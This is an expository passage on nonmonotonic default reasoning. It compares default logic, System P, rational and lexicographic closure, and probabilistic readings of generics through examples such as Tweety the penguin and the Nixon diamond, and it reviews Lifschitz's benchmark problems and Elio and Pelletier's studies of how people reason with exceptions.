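All these systems give the right answer about Tweety the penguin if someone first states that the penguin rule has priority. Critics can fairly object that this assumes what the logic was supposed to explain. Antoniou says the main drawback of fixed priorities is that the user has to supply all of them in advance. Modgil and Prakken also acknowledge that ASPIC+ uses whatever ordering of arguments the user provides.

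A program can work out which rule is more specific from the premises, because they already include "all penguins are birds". Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, treats defaults as possible hypotheses for explaining an answer and prefers the most specific explanation. Other systems derive a ranking from the rules by measuring how exceptional each case is. It is harder to decide which rule should win when the link between the classes is itself a default. For example, the premises might be that dropouts are typically adults, adults are typically employed, and dropouts are typically not employed. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "weak specificity" for the principle that the rule about dropouts should win even though some dropouts are not adults. It distinguishes this from the strong version, which covers cases like penguins, where the link between the classes is strict.

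The objection is too demanding when applied to other priorities. Federal law overrides state law, a later law overrides an earlier one, and a reliable witness outweighs an unreliable one. No logic could derive these priorities from the rules alone, because they are further facts about courts and witnesses. It is reasonable to expect reasoners to be able to argue about them, and Brewka showed how to do this by making "this default has priority over that one" a statement in the language, which other defaults can support or block. But if each of two defaults supports ranking itself below the other, there may be no extension.

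If a puzzle's answer key relies on a priority that the puzzle doesn't state and readers can't derive from the premises, a reader who reasons correctly may still get the wrong answer because a premise is missing.

### Rules without strength

Another objection is that a default does not indicate how reliable it is. "Birds sing", which is true of 55% of birds, and "birds have wings", which is true of nearly all of them, become defaults of the same form. A reasoner can also chain defaults without any loss of confidence, even though chaining the matching "most" premises proves nothing.

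The Stanford Encyclopedia explains Marilyn Ford's point that the order of strict and defeasible steps also matters. Suppose Ann belongs to a flying club. Most members are pilots, and all pilots can read charts. But all members live in the town, and most people in the town can't read charts. The argument that Ann can read charts and the argument that she can't each use one strict rule and one default, and plain default logic gives two extensions. However, the premises about pilots guarantee that most members can read charts, while the premises about the town are compatible with every member being able to.

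Defenders of rules can reply that a ranking restores some of this information. Modgil and Prakken mention probability as one possible basis for ranking rules, and the weakest-link principle then keeps a long argument from being stronger than its weakest step. But a ranking gives only an order. Under the weakest-link principle, an argument with ten independent steps at 90% is no weaker than an argument with one such step, although, as with the ten birds, the ten steps probably don't all hold. And in defeasible logic, ten independent reasons for a conclusion lose to a single opposing rule that outranks each of them, however narrowly. Gilio's system, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, answers the objection by attaching upper and lower probabilities to each rule and calculating how they change with each step, but this brings back the numbers that rules were meant to do without.

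A better defence is that many rules have no numerical strength for a default to leave out. The presumption of innocence is not a version of a statistic, and "wugs are daxy" comes with no figure. A reasoner who turns "90% of birds fly" into a default, however, discards the 90%. The reasoner may still reach a sensible conclusion about Tweety, but can no longer use the premise to decide whether a £10 net is worth buying.

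## Reading the sentence as a claim about normal cases

A default is an instruction, so it can be sensible or foolish but not true or false. "Birds normally fly", however, sounds like a statement of fact, and the obvious reading is that the most normal birds fly. Normality theories of generic meaning start from the same idea. Logicians have used it to work out what follows from a set of such sentences, and on their account the rule about penguins takes precedence over the rule about birds without anyone having to rank the two.

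Imagine sorting the possible cases into levels by how normal they are:

| Level | Cases |
|---|---|
| 0 (most normal) | Birds that fly and are not penguins |
| 1 | Penguins that don't fly, and other birds that don't fly |
| 2 | Penguins that fly |

"If α, normally β" is true when β holds in all the most normal cases where α holds. The most normal birds are on level 0 and all of them fly, so birds normally fly. Level 0 has no penguins, so the most normal penguins are on level 1, and none of them fly. Both generalisations are true, and someone who knows that Tweety is a penguin needs to consider only the penguins.

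If a flightless penguin were on level 0, one of the most normal birds would be flightless, and "birds normally fly" would be false. If a flying penguin were there, "penguins normally don't fly" would be false. So anyone who accepts both sentences, and accepts that penguins are birds, has to regard penguins as abnormal birds. The priority of the more specific sentence therefore follows from what the sentences mean and doesn't have to be added as a separate rule.

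### Circumscription

McCarthy's circumscription is an earlier attempt to reason about normality. It uses a predicate for abnormal things:

∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x) → Flies(x))

On its own, the rule "birds that are not abnormal fly" lets us conclude that Tweety flies only if we first show that Tweety is not abnormal. Circumscription adds the assumption that the set of abnormal things is as small as it can be while keeping the premises true. If the only fact is that Tweety is a bird, the set is empty, so Tweety flies. If we add that Tweety doesn't fly, the set contains just Tweety.

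To include penguins, we need one kind of abnormality for birds that don't fly and another for penguins that do. Tweety the penguin must be abnormal in one of these ways, and neither choice gives a smaller set of abnormalities than the other. Circumscription therefore doesn't determine whether Tweety flies until we specify which kind of abnormality to minimise first.

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, trace the problem to a distinction that the abnormality formula can't express. "Normally, if a bird is a penguin, then it flies" is acceptable under the classical reading of "if", because a normal bird isn't a penguin, which makes the conditional trivially true. "If a bird is a penguin, it normally flies" is false. But both become the same formula, in which being a penguin and not being abnormal together imply flying.

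### The rules of System P

Kraus and colleagues keep the two apart by treating "if α, normally β" as a basic form of statement, written α |∼ β. They then ask which of these statements follow from others. Their main answer, System P, has six rules:

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | α \|∼ α | If it is a bird, it is normally a bird |
| Left Logical Equivalence | If α and β are logically equivalent and α \|∼ γ, then β \|∼ γ | Rewording the condition changes nothing |
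| Right Weakening | If α logically implies β and γ \|∼ α, then γ \|∼ β | Whatever follows deductively from a normal property is also normal |
| And | If α \|∼ β and α \|∼ γ, then α \|∼ β ∧ γ | If birds normally fly and normally sing, they normally do both |
| Or | If α \|∼ γ and β \|∼ γ, then α ∨ β \|∼ γ | If birds normally fly and bats normally fly, an animal that is one or the other normally flies |
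| Cautious Monotonicity | If α \|∼ β and α \|∼ γ, then α ∧ β \|∼ γ | If birds normally sing and normally fly, birds that sing normally fly |

The Or rule gives the answer that default logic couldn't reach about the animal that is either a bird or a bat. Cautious Monotonicity retains part of monotonicity, in that confirming something the reasoner already expected never removes a conclusion. Default logic sometimes breaks this rule too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two defaults, "presume A" and "if A or B, presume not A". A sceptical reasoner with no other information concludes A, and therefore "A or B". But if the reasoner then confirms that "A or B" is true, a second extension appears in which A is false, and the reasoner has to give up A.

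A seventh rule, Cut, follows from the other six. Under this rule, if birds normally sing, and singing birds normally fly, then birds normally fly. Together, Cut and Cautious Monotonicity mean that learning something expected neither adds nor removes conclusions.

Kraus and colleagues proved that a set of "normally" statements obeys all six rules if and only if some ordering of cases by normality makes exactly those statements true. The ordering need not sort every case into levels, since it can leave two cases unranked relative to each other.

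Write p for "penguin", b for "bird" and f for "flies". The premises are p |∼ b, p |∼ ¬f and b |∼ f. The conclusion that penguins, being birds, still don't fly takes one step. Cautious Monotonicity combines the first two premises into

p ∧ b |∼ ¬f

The opposite conclusion, p ∧ b |∼ f, doesn't follow, because the levels above make all the premises true and this statement false. Four more steps show that birds are normally not penguins:

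1. By Right Weakening, p ∧ b |∼ (¬p ∨ ¬f), since anything that doesn't fly is either not a penguin or doesn't fly.
2. By Reflexivity and Right Weakening, ¬p ∧ b |∼ (¬p ∨ ¬f), since the condition already includes "not a penguin".
3. Every bird is a penguin or isn't, so Or and Left Logical Equivalence give b |∼ (¬p ∨ ¬f).
4. And combines this with b |∼ f. A bird that flies, and is either not a penguin or doesn't fly, is not a penguin, so Right Weakening gives b |∼ ¬p.

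The argument needs only that penguins are normally birds, so it also applies to dropouts, who are typically adults but typically not employed, even though adults typically are employed. By Cautious Monotonicity, dropouts who are adults are typically not employed. In the Nixon diamond, neither class is normally part of the other, and System P gives no conclusion about whether someone who is both a Quaker and a Republican is a pacifist.

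### Red birds

System P is too weak to be a complete account. From the single premise that birds normally fly, it doesn't follow that red birds normally fly. There could be just two cases, a flying bird that isn't red and a less normal red bird that doesn't fly. The premise is then true, since the most normal bird flies, but the most normal red bird doesn't fly. The same argument applies to yellow birds, sparrows and birds called Tweety.

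Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, call this kind of gap "particularly annoying". It arises because System P is monotonic in one respect. A more detailed description of Tweety can change the conclusion, but adding a rule to the premises never removes a rule that System P has already derived. "Red birds normally don't fly" could be added without contradicting "birds normally fly". System P therefore can't derive "red birds normally fly" from "birds normally fly", because it couldn't withdraw that result if the new rule were added.

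To fill the gap, Lehmann and Magidor require a further principle, rational monotonicity:

if α |∼ γ holds and α |∼ ¬β does not, then α ∧ β |∼ γ

New information should remove a conclusion only if the reasoner expected the opposite of that information. Kraus and colleagues defend this principle with an example. Suppose you expect a party to be great, but you wouldn't expect that if Peter came. Then you should also expect Peter not to come. Any ordering that sorts all cases into levels of normality satisfies the principle.

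Rational monotonicity is more controversial than the rules of System P, and the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a counterexample by Robert Stalnaker. The previous section's default that a bird flies unless it is a penguin is another kind of counterexample. A reasoner with only this default expects Tweety to fly and takes no view on whether Tweety is a penguin, but stops expecting Tweety to fly on learning that Tweety is one. Lehmann, in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, accepts that such defaults conflict with rational monotonicity and prefers to do without such defaults. Rational monotonicity is easier to defend if "normally" means "almost always". If almost all birds fly but a sizeable share of penguins don't, then penguins must be rare among birds, and it is reasonable to expect that Tweety isn't one.

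Even with this principle, it doesn't follow that red birds normally fly. A reasoner can satisfy the principle by accepting either that red birds normally fly or that birds normally aren't red. Lehmann and Magidor proved that keeping only the conclusions common to all the acceptable choices gives the same conclusions as System P, so a reasoner who wants to conclude more has to pick one of those choices.

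### Computing the rational closure

Their choice, the rational closure, treats every case as being as normal as the premises allow. Judea Pearl proposed an equivalent system called System Z. Take four premises:

- Penguins are normally birds.
- Birds normally fly.
- Penguins normally don't fly.
- Birds normally have wings.

The first premise could be strict without changing any of the answers below. The method gives each description a rank, which measures how exceptional it is:

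1. Temporarily treat all four premises as strict rules. A description has rank 0 if something could fit it without breaking any of them. "Bird" has rank 0, because a winged, flying bird that isn't a penguin breaks no rule. "Penguin" does not, because a penguin would have to both fly and not fly.
2. Drop the two rules about birds, because "bird" already has a rank, and keep the two about penguins. Any remaining description that fits the rules still in force has rank 1. "Penguin" now fits, since a penguin can be a bird that doesn't fly.
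3. Drop the rules about penguins as well. The remaining consistent descriptions, such as "penguin that flies", have rank 2.

The rule α |∼ β is in the rational closure if "α and β" has a lower rank than "α and not β".

| Question | Rank if yes | Rank if no | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do birds fly? | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Do red birds fly? | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Do birds have wings? | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Do penguins fly? | 2 | 1 | No |
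| Do black penguins fly? | 2 | 1 | No |
| Do penguins have wings? | 1 | 1 | No conclusion |

We can conclude that red birds fly because no premise makes a red bird exceptional, so "red bird that flies" has rank 0. A program can do all of this with ordinary deductive logic. For n rules without quantifiers, Lehmann and Magidor's procedure needs at most on the order of n² consistency checks.

### Do penguins have wings?

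The last row of the table is disappointing. No premise suggests that penguins lack wings, and most readers would expect them to have wings, as birds normally do. But step 2 drops both rules about birds, even though only the one about flying conflicts with what we know about penguins. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the drowning problem, and it affects every exceptional case. For example, we also can't conclude that a bird has wings if an injury keeps it from flying.

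Lehmann and Magidor knew of this result and defended it. Suppose most Swedes are tall and blond, and we are about to meet Jon, a short Swede. Under rational closure, we can't infer whether Jon is blond, because short Swedes are exceptional. If we later learn that most short Swedes are blond, we can add that rule. But if we had assumed they were blond and then learned that only half are, we couldn't correct the mistake by adding "short Swedes are normally not blond", because that would be false too.

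This is a good reason for caution, and the guess about red birds is easier to correct. If half of red birds turned out to be flightless, we could add "birds normally aren't red", which would have to be true if almost all birds fly. Rational closure would then give no conclusion about red birds. But the policy requires the kind of lists that defaults were supposed to make unnecessary. Someone has to write separate rules that penguins have wings, have feathers and lay eggs, and then do the same for ostriches and kiwis.

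Whether one exception should cast doubt on other properties also depends on what connects them. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Robert Koons's proposal that causal relations matter. Penguins' inability to fly is a reason to doubt that they have the strong forelimb muscles flight requires, but not to doubt properties unrelated to flight. In an experiment by Pelletier and Elio, people learned that one student club broke the usual rule of admitting only students. They were more likely to expect the same of a second club if both had struggled to keep up the minimum membership. Rules of the form "normally, birds fly" contain no such causal information, so a method that uses only these rules cannot tell which other properties an exception casts doubt on.

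### Counting violations

Lehmann later argued that "birds fly" has two readings. On the prototypical reading, it means that typical birds fly. A penguin isn't a typical bird, so the sentence gives no information about it, and rational closure is the right logic. On the presumptive reading, we presume that a bird flies unless there is evidence that it doesn't. We treat each presumption separately, so we can still presume that penguins have wings even though we know they don't fly.

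Lehmann proposed lexicographic closure for the presumptive reading. *The lexicographic closure as a revision process* also credits Benferhat and colleagues, who arrived at it independently. The method uses the same ranks but counts the rules each case breaks. It compares the counts for the highest-ranked rules first and uses lower ranks only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second.

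| Kind of penguin | Penguin rules broken | Bird rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| Flightless bird with wings | 0 | 1 |
| Flightless bird without wings | 0 | 2 |
| Flying bird with wings | 1 | 0 |
| Flying bird without wings | 1 | 1 |
| Flightless and not a bird | 1 | 0 |

The first row is the best available case, so under this method penguins are birds that have wings but don't fly. The method also satisfies rational monotonicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Benferhat and colleagues compared people's answers with both methods, and the results suggested a preference for lexicographic closure but weren't conclusive.

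Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl's maximum entropy method also implies that penguins normally have wings. It gives each rule a weight, with more weight for more specific rules, and scores a case by adding up the weights of the rules it breaks. Lower scores are more normal. In this example, each bird rule has weight 1 and each penguin rule has weight 2. A flightless penguin scores 1 if it has wings and 2 if it doesn't, so the winged penguin is more normal.

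The two methods can disagree. Suppose we learn that a certain penguin either flies or has no wings. Under lexicographic closure, breaking one penguin rule is worse than breaking any number of bird rules, so we conclude that the penguin is a wingless bird that doesn't fly. Under the maximum entropy method, breaking one penguin rule is only as bad as breaking two bird rules, so we can't conclude whether the penguin flies, or even whether it is a bird. Lehmann gives this example without claiming that it favours either method, and nothing in the premises seems to settle which is right.

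Counting violations also makes the answer depend on how the rules are written. From "Swedes are normally tall" and "Swedes are normally blond", lexicographic closure concludes that short Jon is blond, because a short blond Swede breaks only one rule. Suppose we add "Swedes are normally either both tall and blond or neither", which already follows from the other two rules by System P. A short blond Swede now breaks the rule about height and the new rule, while a short dark-haired Swede breaks the rules about height and hair. Each breaks two rules, so lexicographic closure no longer concludes that Jon is blond. Lehmann proves that such changes can occur and considers them unavoidable on the presumptive reading. Rational closure does not have this problem, because adding a rule that it already contains never changes it.

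*A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) compares lexicographic closure with MP-closure, another strengthening of rational closure. According to *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018), researchers commonly regard rational closure as the basic system on which to build bolder ones. This fits Lehmann and Magidor's view that a reasonable system should accept everything in the rational closure and may accept more.

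### Probabilities arbitrarily close to 1

So far, "normal" has referred only to an order of levels, without numbers. We can connect this order to probability by giving each level a total probability that is a small fraction, say one hundredth, of the previous level's. Nearly all the probability among birds is then on level 0, where every bird flies, and nearly all the probability among penguins is on level 1, where no penguin flies. As the fraction shrinks towards zero, the probability that a bird flies and the probability that a penguin doesn't both approach 1.

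The philosopher Ernest Adams had already used this idea to define when one conditional statement follows from others, and Pearl later applied it to default reasoning. The probability of α |∼ β is the conditional probability P(β | α), where α itself must have a probability above zero. On Adams's definition, a conclusion follows from a set of premises if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever each premise has probability at least 1 − δ, the conclusion has probability at least 1 − ε

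We can make the conclusion as close to certain as we like by making the premises close enough to certain. Lehmann and Magidor show that this criterion gives exactly the conclusions of System P, provided the set of premises is finite and all the premises can be nearly certain together. Reasoning about the most normal cases and reasoning with very high probabilities are quite different ideas that lead to the same logic, which is strong evidence that the six rules are not just a matter of taste.

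The probabilities also explain the result about red birds, because the probability that a bird flies can be almost 1 even if no birds of some rare kind fly. Suppose there are a million birds, and the only flightless ones are the 100 that are red. The probability that a bird flies is 0.9999, and the probability that a red bird flies is 0. Adding more flying birds that aren't red brings the first probability as close to 1 as we like without changing the second.

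Rational monotonicity also has a probabilistic counterpart, which uses infinitesimals instead of a limit. Infinitesimals are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. "Normally" then means "with a probability equal to 1 or infinitesimally below it". Lehmann and Magidor show that such models always obey rational monotonicity.

### What goes wrong at 0.9

It is tempting to replace "arbitrarily close to 1" with a practical figure such as 0.9 and keep the rules. But half of them fail, starting with And, as the ten birds that each had a 0.9 probability of flying have already suggested. The table gives an example for each rule that fails at a threshold of 0.9, and for Cut:

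| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| And | 90 of 100 birds fly, 90 sing, and every bird does at least one | Only 80 of 100 do both (80%) |
| Cautious Monotonicity | As above | Only 80 of the 90 singers fly (about 89%) |
| Cut | 90 of 100 birds sing, and 81 of those 90 fly | If none of the others fly, only 81 of 100 birds fly (81%) |
| Or | 9 of 10 birds in the garden sing, and 9 of 10 in the park | If 8 birds visit both and all 8 sing, only 10 of the 12 birds sing (about 83%) |

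Rational monotonicity fails more badly. Suppose that 90 of 100 birds fly, that 11 are red, and that all 10 flightless birds are red. At a threshold of 0.9, "birds fly" is true but "birds are not red" is false, since only 89% of birds are not red. Rational monotonicity then implies that red birds fly, but only one of the 11 does.

This is consistent with Adams's result, because his definition lets the standard for the premises depend on the conclusion. To guarantee that two properties occur together in 90% of birds, each must occur in at least 95%. With ten properties, each must occur in at least 99%. A fixed threshold can't rise in this way as properties are added, which also explains the lottery paradox.

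A threshold of one half can still work if we restrict which probabilities are allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by Benferhat and colleagues in which each possible case must be more probable than all the less probable cases combined. Three cases with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 meet this condition. Whatever the reasoner learns, the most probable remaining case then has more than half of the remaining probability, so "more probable than not" obeys all the rules of System P. Ordinary populations seldom meet the condition, however, and a fair lottery with three or more tickets never does.

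The logic of normal cases therefore can't be applied unchanged to "most". Even the result that birds are normally not penguins fails for "most". Suppose that 97 of 100 birds are penguins, that 49 of the penguins don't fly and 48 do, and that the other three birds all fly. Then most birds fly (51 of 100) and most penguins don't (49 of 97), but nearly all the birds are penguins.

System P suits rules that are close to certain, or that describe what is normal without implying any proportion. Given "birds normally fly" and "birds normally sing", a reasoner may conclude that Tweety, a bird, flies and sings. But "most birds fly" and "most birds sing" don't even imply that most birds do both.

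## Which conclusions count as correct

The readings differ on the six questions below, as well as on whether Tweety both flies and sings. Kirkpatrick and Sterken include a version of each of the six among their 20 patterns.

1. Birds fly, penguins don't, and all penguins are birds. Does Tweety the penguin fly?
2. Birds fly, and Tweety is a red bird. Does Tweety fly?
3. Dogs are hairy, dogs have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog. Is Fido hairy?
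4. Students are adults, adults have driving licences, and Sam is a student. Does Sam have a licence?
5. Adults have driving licences, and Mary doesn't have one. Is Mary an adult?
6. Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, nobody is both, and doves and hawks are all politically active as a rule. Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican. Is he politically active?

Each generalisation in the table is interpreted as a "most" statement in the first column of answers, as a default in the second, and as a claim about normal cases in the last three.

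| Question | Proportion | Default logic | System P | Rational closure | Lexicographic closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Tweety the penguin fly? | Probably not | No, if the penguin rule has priority | No | No | No |
| Does Tweety the red bird fly? | Probably, if colour is irrelevant | Yes | No conclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Is Fido hairy? | Probably, if hair and legs are unrelated | Yes | No conclusion | No conclusion | Yes |
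| Does Sam have a licence? | Not settled | Yes | No conclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Is Mary an adult? | Depends on the population | No conclusion | No conclusion | No | No |
| Is Nixon politically active? | Not settled | Yes | No conclusion | No conclusion | Yes |

Only the question of whether a penguin flies gets the same answer under every approach, and default logic needs a priority among its defaults to reach it. If "most birds fly" is read as a claim about proportions, the answer is based on penguins, the narrower class, most of which don't fly.

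To conclude that the red bird flies, a reasoner who relies on proportions has to assume that red birds are as likely to fly as other birds. Default logic allows the conclusion without this assumption, because nothing in the premises blocks the default.

In Fido's case, suppose that 90 of 100 dogs are hairy and 90 have four legs. The ten dogs without four legs could all be hairless or all be hairy, so the premises allow any share of them to be hairy, from none to all. If hair and number of legs are unrelated, the share is 90%. Default logic treats the two defaults separately and concludes that Fido is hairy. The two closures disagree about Fido's hair for the same reason that they disagree about penguins' wings.

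Proportions give even less support to the conclusion that Sam, a student, has a licence. Suppose 800 of 1,000 adults have licences and 90 of 100 students are adults. All 90 could be among the 200 adults without a licence. Default logic still applies one default to conclude that Sam is an adult and the other to conclude that Sam has a licence. Both closures reach the same conclusion, because a student who is an adult with a licence breaks no rule and is therefore among the most normal students.

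### Mary's driving licence

If all adults had driving licences and Mary had none, it would follow deductively that Mary is not an adult. Kirkpatrick and Sterken include the version with exceptions among their 15 uncontroversial patterns, so they count "Mary isn't an adult" as a correct default conclusion. Whether it is a good guess depends on what share of people without licences are adults.

Suppose that 80% of adults have licences, that no children do, and that adults are 75% of the population. In a group of 1,000 people, the numbers are:

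| | Licence | No licence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| Children | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Mary is one of the 400 people without a licence, and 150 of them are adults. The probability that she is an adult is 150/400, or 0.375, so "Mary isn't an adult" is the better guess.

Now suppose that adults are 90% of the population. There are 900 adults, of whom 180 have no licence, and 100 children. The probability that Mary is an adult is 180/280, or about 0.64, so the better guess is that she is. The generalisation about adults is as true as before.

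With a for the share of adults in the population and r for the share of adults who have licences, and still assuming that no children have them, the formula is

P(adult | no licence) = a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + 1 − a)

If no children have a licence and the share of adults who have one, r, is 0.8, a person without a licence is more likely than not to be an adult once adults make up more than five sixths of the population. When r is 0.95, the threshold is about 95%. A stronger generalisation makes it safer to infer that someone without a licence is not an adult, but as long as some adults have no licence, the inference fails in some populations. For example, if Mary has no licence but works in an office that employs only adults, she is still an adult.

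The random-worlds method puts the probability that Mary is an adult at about 0.25, given only the 80%. But this figure depends on assuming, for lack of information, that a child is as likely as not to have a driving licence.

Default logic draws no conclusion about Mary because it uses a default in only one direction, from being an adult to having a licence. Other systems also allow the inference from not having a licence to not being an adult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one called conditional entailment, by Hector Geffner and Judea Pearl, which treats a default as an ordinary "if" statement plus an assumption that nothing is abnormal. Allowing backward inferences can also block forward ones. Suppose we add the default that people with licences own cars, and the fact that Sam the student doesn't own one. Default logic still concludes that Sam is an adult with a licence.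 Conditional entailment concludes neither, because the missing car is a reason to doubt that Sam has a licence, and therefore that he is an adult.

The encyclopedia reports that scholars disagree about whether and when defaults should work backwards. They clearly shouldn't in some legal cases. If people who misbehave may normally be denied access to a library, and a professor may not be denied access, that is no evidence that the professor is behaving well. Reasoning backwards about facts can be sensible, but only with some idea of the population's makeup. If adults normally have a licence and Mary doesn't have one, rational closure concludes that she isn't an adult, because an adult without a licence breaks a rule and a child without one doesn't. That is a reasonable way to rank cases by normality, but the ranking doesn't depend on how many adults and children there are.

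### Two routes to the same conclusion

The question about Nixon is the extended Nixon diamond. Default logic gives two extensions. In one, Nixon is politically active because he is a dove, and in the other because he is a hawk. A sceptical reasoner can't say whether he is a dove or a hawk but can accept that he is politically active, since both extensions contain that conclusion. Logicians call this a floating conclusion.

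In defeasible logic, the rules about Quakers and Republicans block each other. The reasoner can't establish either that Nixon is a dove or that he is a hawk, so neither rule about political activity applies. Lexicographic closure reaches the same conclusion as default logic, because Nixon has to break the rule about Quakers or the rule about Republicans but doesn't have to break either rule about political activity.

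Both routes could be wrong, even though they lead to the same conclusion. The premises rule out Nixon being both a dove and a hawk, but allow him to be neither. Suppose that, of 100 Quaker Republicans, 30 are doves, 30 are hawks and 40 are neither, and that 80% of the doves and hawks are politically active but only 20% of the others are. Then 56 of the 100 are politically active. If there are instead 10 doves, 10 hawks and 80 others, only 32 are politically active at the same rates. People with conflicting loyalties may well tend to stay out of politics, and the premises about doves and hawks don't rule that out.

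### Agreement among experts

Vladimir Lifschitz tried to provide a common standard with a set of benchmark problems, which he presented at a workshop in 1988. The 1989 version had 25 problems, with the answers that researchers generally accepted. According to Elio and Pelletier (1993), in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, every later theory was supposed to produce these answers. Some theorists used the list this way. For example, *The Modal Logic Z Applied to Lifschitz's Benchmark Problems for Formal Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1993), a doctoral dissertation, defends a logic by showing that it solves the problems.

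The first four problems are about two heavy blocks, A and B, and the rule that heavy blocks are normally on a certain table.

| Problem | Further information | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is not on the table | B is on the table |
| 2 | A is not on the table, and B is red | B is on the table |
| 3 | Heavy blocks are normally red, A is not on the table, and B is not red | B is on the table, and A is red |
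| 4 | A may be an exception to the rule | B is on the table |

Later problems cover inheritance, the way classes pass properties on to their subclasses and members. They include the ordinary Nixon diamond, where the accepted answer is to draw no conclusion about Republican Quakers, and a version of the extended diamond, where the accepted answer is that they are politically active.

A shared list prevents theorists from choosing only the examples that suit them, and it makes failures on simple problems easy to see. But its accepted answers also favour some systems over others. Problem 3 has the same form as the question about Fido, since each block is exceptional in one way and the accepted answer is that it is normal in the other. Rational closure fails this problem, although Lehmann and Magidor had reasons for its caution. It also fails the extended Nixon diamond, as does defeasible logic.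 These systems are wrong if the accepted answers define correctness, but the list contains no argument that would persuade their supporters.

Experts had already found that they disagreed about which conclusions were correct. In *A Clash of Intuitions* (1987), Touretzky, Horty and Thomason compared several inheritance systems that all seemed sound and intuitive to them, and found cases where the systems gave conflicting answers.

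One dispute is about when a specific rule overrides a general one. Elephants are typically grey, but royal elephants typically aren't. Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant. Erik Sandewall argued that Clyde is clearly not grey, because African elephants are grey only because they are elephants, and the rule about royal elephants overrides the rule about elephants. Touretzky and colleagues answered with an example of the same form. Men typically drink beer, marines and chaplains are typically men, and chaplains typically don't drink beer. George is a marine chaplain. Sandewall's principle implies that George doesn't drink beer, but most people would hesitate to conclude that. Touretzky and colleagues point out that the answer depends on how many marines drink beer. If nearly all of them do, and only a modest majority of chaplains abstain, it is better to guess that George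 drinks beer.

A diagram of the classes and rules looks the same for George as for Clyde, so if people are right to answer the two questions differently, no method that uses only the diagram can get both right.

Another dispute is whether to start from the general class or the individual. Suppose the members of a club are typically Quakers and Republicans, so it is unclear whether they are pacifists. The club's treasurers are typically members but typically not Republicans. A reasoner who starts with the treasurers sees that the argument from being Republican does not apply to them, and concludes that they are typically pacifists. A reasoner who starts with general classes and passes properties down has no conclusion about whether members are pacifists to pass on, and so reaches none about the treasurers.

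Touretzky and colleagues also disagreed with others about what counts as a contradiction. Default logic allows both "elephants are typically grey" and "elephants are typically not grey", but Touretzky's system treats the pair as inconsistent, on the grounds that it makes no sense to believe both about the typical elephant. Touretzky and colleagues concluded that there may be no single best system, just as there is more than one deductive logic.

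### What people conclude

Researchers often defended these logics by pointing out how well people cope with exceptions. But according to Pelletier and Elio (1997), in *What Should Default Reasoning Be, by Default?*, those researchers used no evidence about how people do it.

Elio and Pelletier began to collect that evidence by giving Lifschitz's first four problems to 80 psychology students. They rewrote the problems about blocks as everyday stories. In one, electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, the Craftsman drill is on the workbench, and the question is where the Black and Decker drill is. Students wrote their own answers and could say they couldn't tell. Half the students answered for themselves, and the others said what a robot should conclude.

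Overall, 58.5% of the answers matched the experts', 10% said that the second object was like the exception, 13.9% gave some other conclusion, and 17.6% were "can't tell". The share matching the experts' was 76% when students knew only that the first object was not in its usual place and the story mentioned no similarities between the objects. It was 45% when they knew where the first object was and the story did mention similarities.

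When students answered for themselves, only about 44% of their answers to Problem 3 matched the experts', compared with 60% or more on each of the other problems. Elio and Pelletier tentatively suggest that this is because people who find an object unusual in one way expect it to be unusual in others. If so, these people reason about the drill much as rational closure treats Fido, although they often draw a different conclusion where rational closure draws none.

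Elio and Pelletier (1996), in *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions*, then tested which similarities matter. In one story, medical journals are usually in the Health Sciences library, but *Cardiac News* is in a reading room in the Department of Medicine. Participants had to say where another medical journal, *Drug Developments*, was. One group learned nothing else. Another learned that both journals are Canadian, monthly and light blue. A third learned that both are expensive, that copies of both have gone missing, and that medical students consult both every day, which might explain why *Cardiac News* is in the reading room. Each group had 23 people.

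| Similarity | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule | Other answer | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 70% | 12% | 11% | 7% |
| Superficial | 54% | 18% | 25% | 3% |
| Could explain the exception | 45% | 19% | 15% | 21% |

People applied the rule least when they had a reason to think that the second journal was also an exception. This is sensible, because if the university keeps expensive, popular journals in the reading room, *Drug Developments* is probably there. The lower figure for superficial similarities is harder to defend, though Elio and Pelletier suggest that people may have thought details meant to be irrelevant were relevant.

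On the proportion reading, an exception can affect what you conclude about another object even if no similarity between the two is stated. Suppose you think it equally likely that 60% or 90% of heavy blocks are on the table. Your probability that B is on it is 0.75. Finding that A is not on the table is four times as likely if the share is 60%, so the probability that it is 60% rises to 0.8, and your probability for B falls to 0.66. B is still more likely than not to be on the table, so the accepted answer to problem 1 is right as a best guess. But its assumption that A has no bearing on B is wrong unless the share is known or the rule isn't about shares.

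People were less consistent about inheritance. In an early pilot study, participants were told that animals normally don't fly, birds normally do and ostriches normally don't. Nearly 90% concluded that birds other than ostriches fly. The figure fell to 53% when the premises also included bats as animals that normally fly, although bats have no obvious bearing on birds. The larger 1996 experiment, with 64 people, mostly did not reproduce this drop. In stories about trees and snakes with the same structure, the figures were 72% without a counterpart to the bat premise and 69% with one.

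That experiment instead found that people applied the rule less often when the story gave the sizes of the classes. In stories about cigarette taxes and medieval instruments, 69% applied the rule to the equivalent of other birds when the story didn't give the sizes. When it did, only 47% applied it, or 41% if there was an equivalent of bats. The sizes gave no reason to change the answer, but they may have reminded people that man-made classes vary a lot.

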